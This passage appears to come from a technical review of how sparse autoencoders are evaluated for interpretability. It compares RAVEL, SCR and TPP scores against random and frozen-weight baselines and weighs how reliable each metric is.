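Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs on RAVEL, but only the soft-frozen decoder baseline does, scoring 0.73 against the trained SAE's 0.72. If changing nothing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder baseline achieves about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over that score, and the frozen encoder baseline about two thirds. RAVEL can therefore separate learned directions from fully random ones.

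The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given concept direction $c$. The rule allows the latent's direction to become $0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$, because its length is one and its similarity to $r$ is exactly 0.8. Its similarity to the concept is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a concept lies within the allowed region around any of the random directions is below one in $10^{315}$. Their calculation rules out a close match between a latent and a concept, but not a partial match like this one.

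They also tried stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95, which lower the largest possible similarity to a concept from 0.6 to 0.44 and 0.31. The RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681. One would expect this drop if the score comes from the learned part of each direction, but differences this small could be noise.

Their significance tests are also more favourable to RAVEL than the headline is. Across two designs, three sites and five kinds of restriction, the fully trained SAE scored significantly higher in 20 of 30 comparisons. Of the other ten, six involve the soft-frozen decoder and four involve JumpReLU SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. None of the SAEs at that layer does much better than changing nothing, so a tie there is uninformative.

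At layer 12, the results are too noisy to show that the trained and soft-frozen SAEs are equal. The soft-frozen decoder leads by 0.008, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.09 to +0.11. The trained SAEs' scores also have a standard deviation of 0.049, about five times what Vafaii and colleagues found at the same layer, perhaps because the width, the training data or the scoring setup differed. If the larger figure is typical, most published RAVEL gaps between designs are too small to establish with one SAE per design.

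Across the six versions of each design, RAVEL and explained variance rank the SAEs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.77 for BatchTopK and 0.89 for JumpReLU. This agrees with earlier evidence that RAVEL partly rewards good reconstruction. A soft-frozen SAE reconstructs nearly as well as a trained one, so soft-freezing may lower the RAVEL score only slightly.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, where some features occurred more often than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them frequent ones. TopK recovered 43%. In an earlier abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the later version, they dropped this claim and described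 the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs. The later interpretation is better, because low scores on artificial data and uninformative scores on real data don't prove that SAEs fail on real data.

Results on artificial data also conflict over which design is best. Matryoshka matched the true features best in *SynthSAEBench*, but worst among the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the same data. The two experiments used different training settings and measured the match differently. *SynthSAEBench* also reports that many of Matryoshka's latents died at low L0 without a training loss adapted to nesting.

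### Replies and related controls

*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) followed up on the soft-frozen baseline by removing latents and measuring the causal effect. A fully trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one and 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one (p = 0.02). So a causal test can detect the benefit of letting the decoder learn freely, but most of the advantage over an untrained dictionary comes from the encoder.

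The same paper weakens Korznikov and colleagues' suggestion that SAEs do most of their learning without moving far from their starting directions. They found similarities to the starting directions of around 0.8 after 10% of training in one JumpReLU SAE. In the follow-up, the median similarity between the freely trained decoder's starting and final directions was only 0.23.

Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on randomly initialised Pythia models often get interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. Karvonen and colleagues' result for a random Pythia-1B showed that TPP has the same weakness. RAVEL avoids this problem because a random model can't answer its factual questions, such as those about Paris.

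Korznikov and colleagues didn't run SCR or TPP on their frozen SAEs. Doing so would take little compute and would show whether SCR can detect the soft-frozen decoder, which RAVEL can't.

### Which findings depend on SCR and TPP

Three of the main SAEBench results rely on these two scores. The table compares each result with the smallest difference that can be distinguished from scoring noise, using Chanin's figures for 20 latents on the 65k SAE. The experiments on GPT-2 small, the MIB results on causal variables and the comparison of BeFOND with other designs use neither score.

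| | SCR difference (0.03 needed) | TPP difference (0.06 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka over BatchTopK, 65k, L0 of about 80 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Gemma Scope, 16k over 65k, layer 12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 over layer 9 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

All three SCR differences are at least three times the threshold for distinguishing them from noise. The TPP differences are close to the threshold or below it, so these pairs of SAEs alone provide little evidence about TPP. The threshold for the two layers of Gemma-2-9B also comes from a different model. TPP was much less noisy on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the difference of 0.07 would be clear with that little noise.

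The earlier measurements of absorption and of overlap between latents support the first two results. The difference between layers comes from one pair of SAEs, and no comparable measurements support it.

### The case for keeping SCR

Chanin recommends dropping both scores, which seems right for TPP but too broad for SCR. With 10 latents, SCR tracks true quality fairly well on the main artificial dataset, drops to zero when the decoder is shuffled, and separates different designs better than RAVEL does. Its fall during training may reflect a real change in BatchTopK SAEs. The worst failures come at 50 latents and above, and researchers can avoid those settings. But the perfect dictionary's low score is still a good reason not to trust small differences or treat a higher SCR score as proof of more accurate latents.

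RAVEL also can't replace SCR for finding and removing a concept by hand, because RAVEL's mask can include any number of latents.

There is less evidence that TPP is reliable. At the usual settings, its scores are noisy, unrelated to the quality of the directions on the main artificial dataset, and higher for a random language model than for a trained one. Large gaps between designs, such as Matryoshka's lead over ReLU, probably do reflect real differences, because they are consistent across SAEBench.

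RAVEL tests a stronger claim than the other two scores because only RAVEL measures how the model's behaviour changes after an intervention on a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, require such a measurement for the strongest claims about features and place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence. However, nobody has checked RAVEL against known features, so it could have good repeatability and still mostly measure reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training the three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE, with several seeds. For RAVEL, this would show how much of a new design's lead depends on the directions it has learned.
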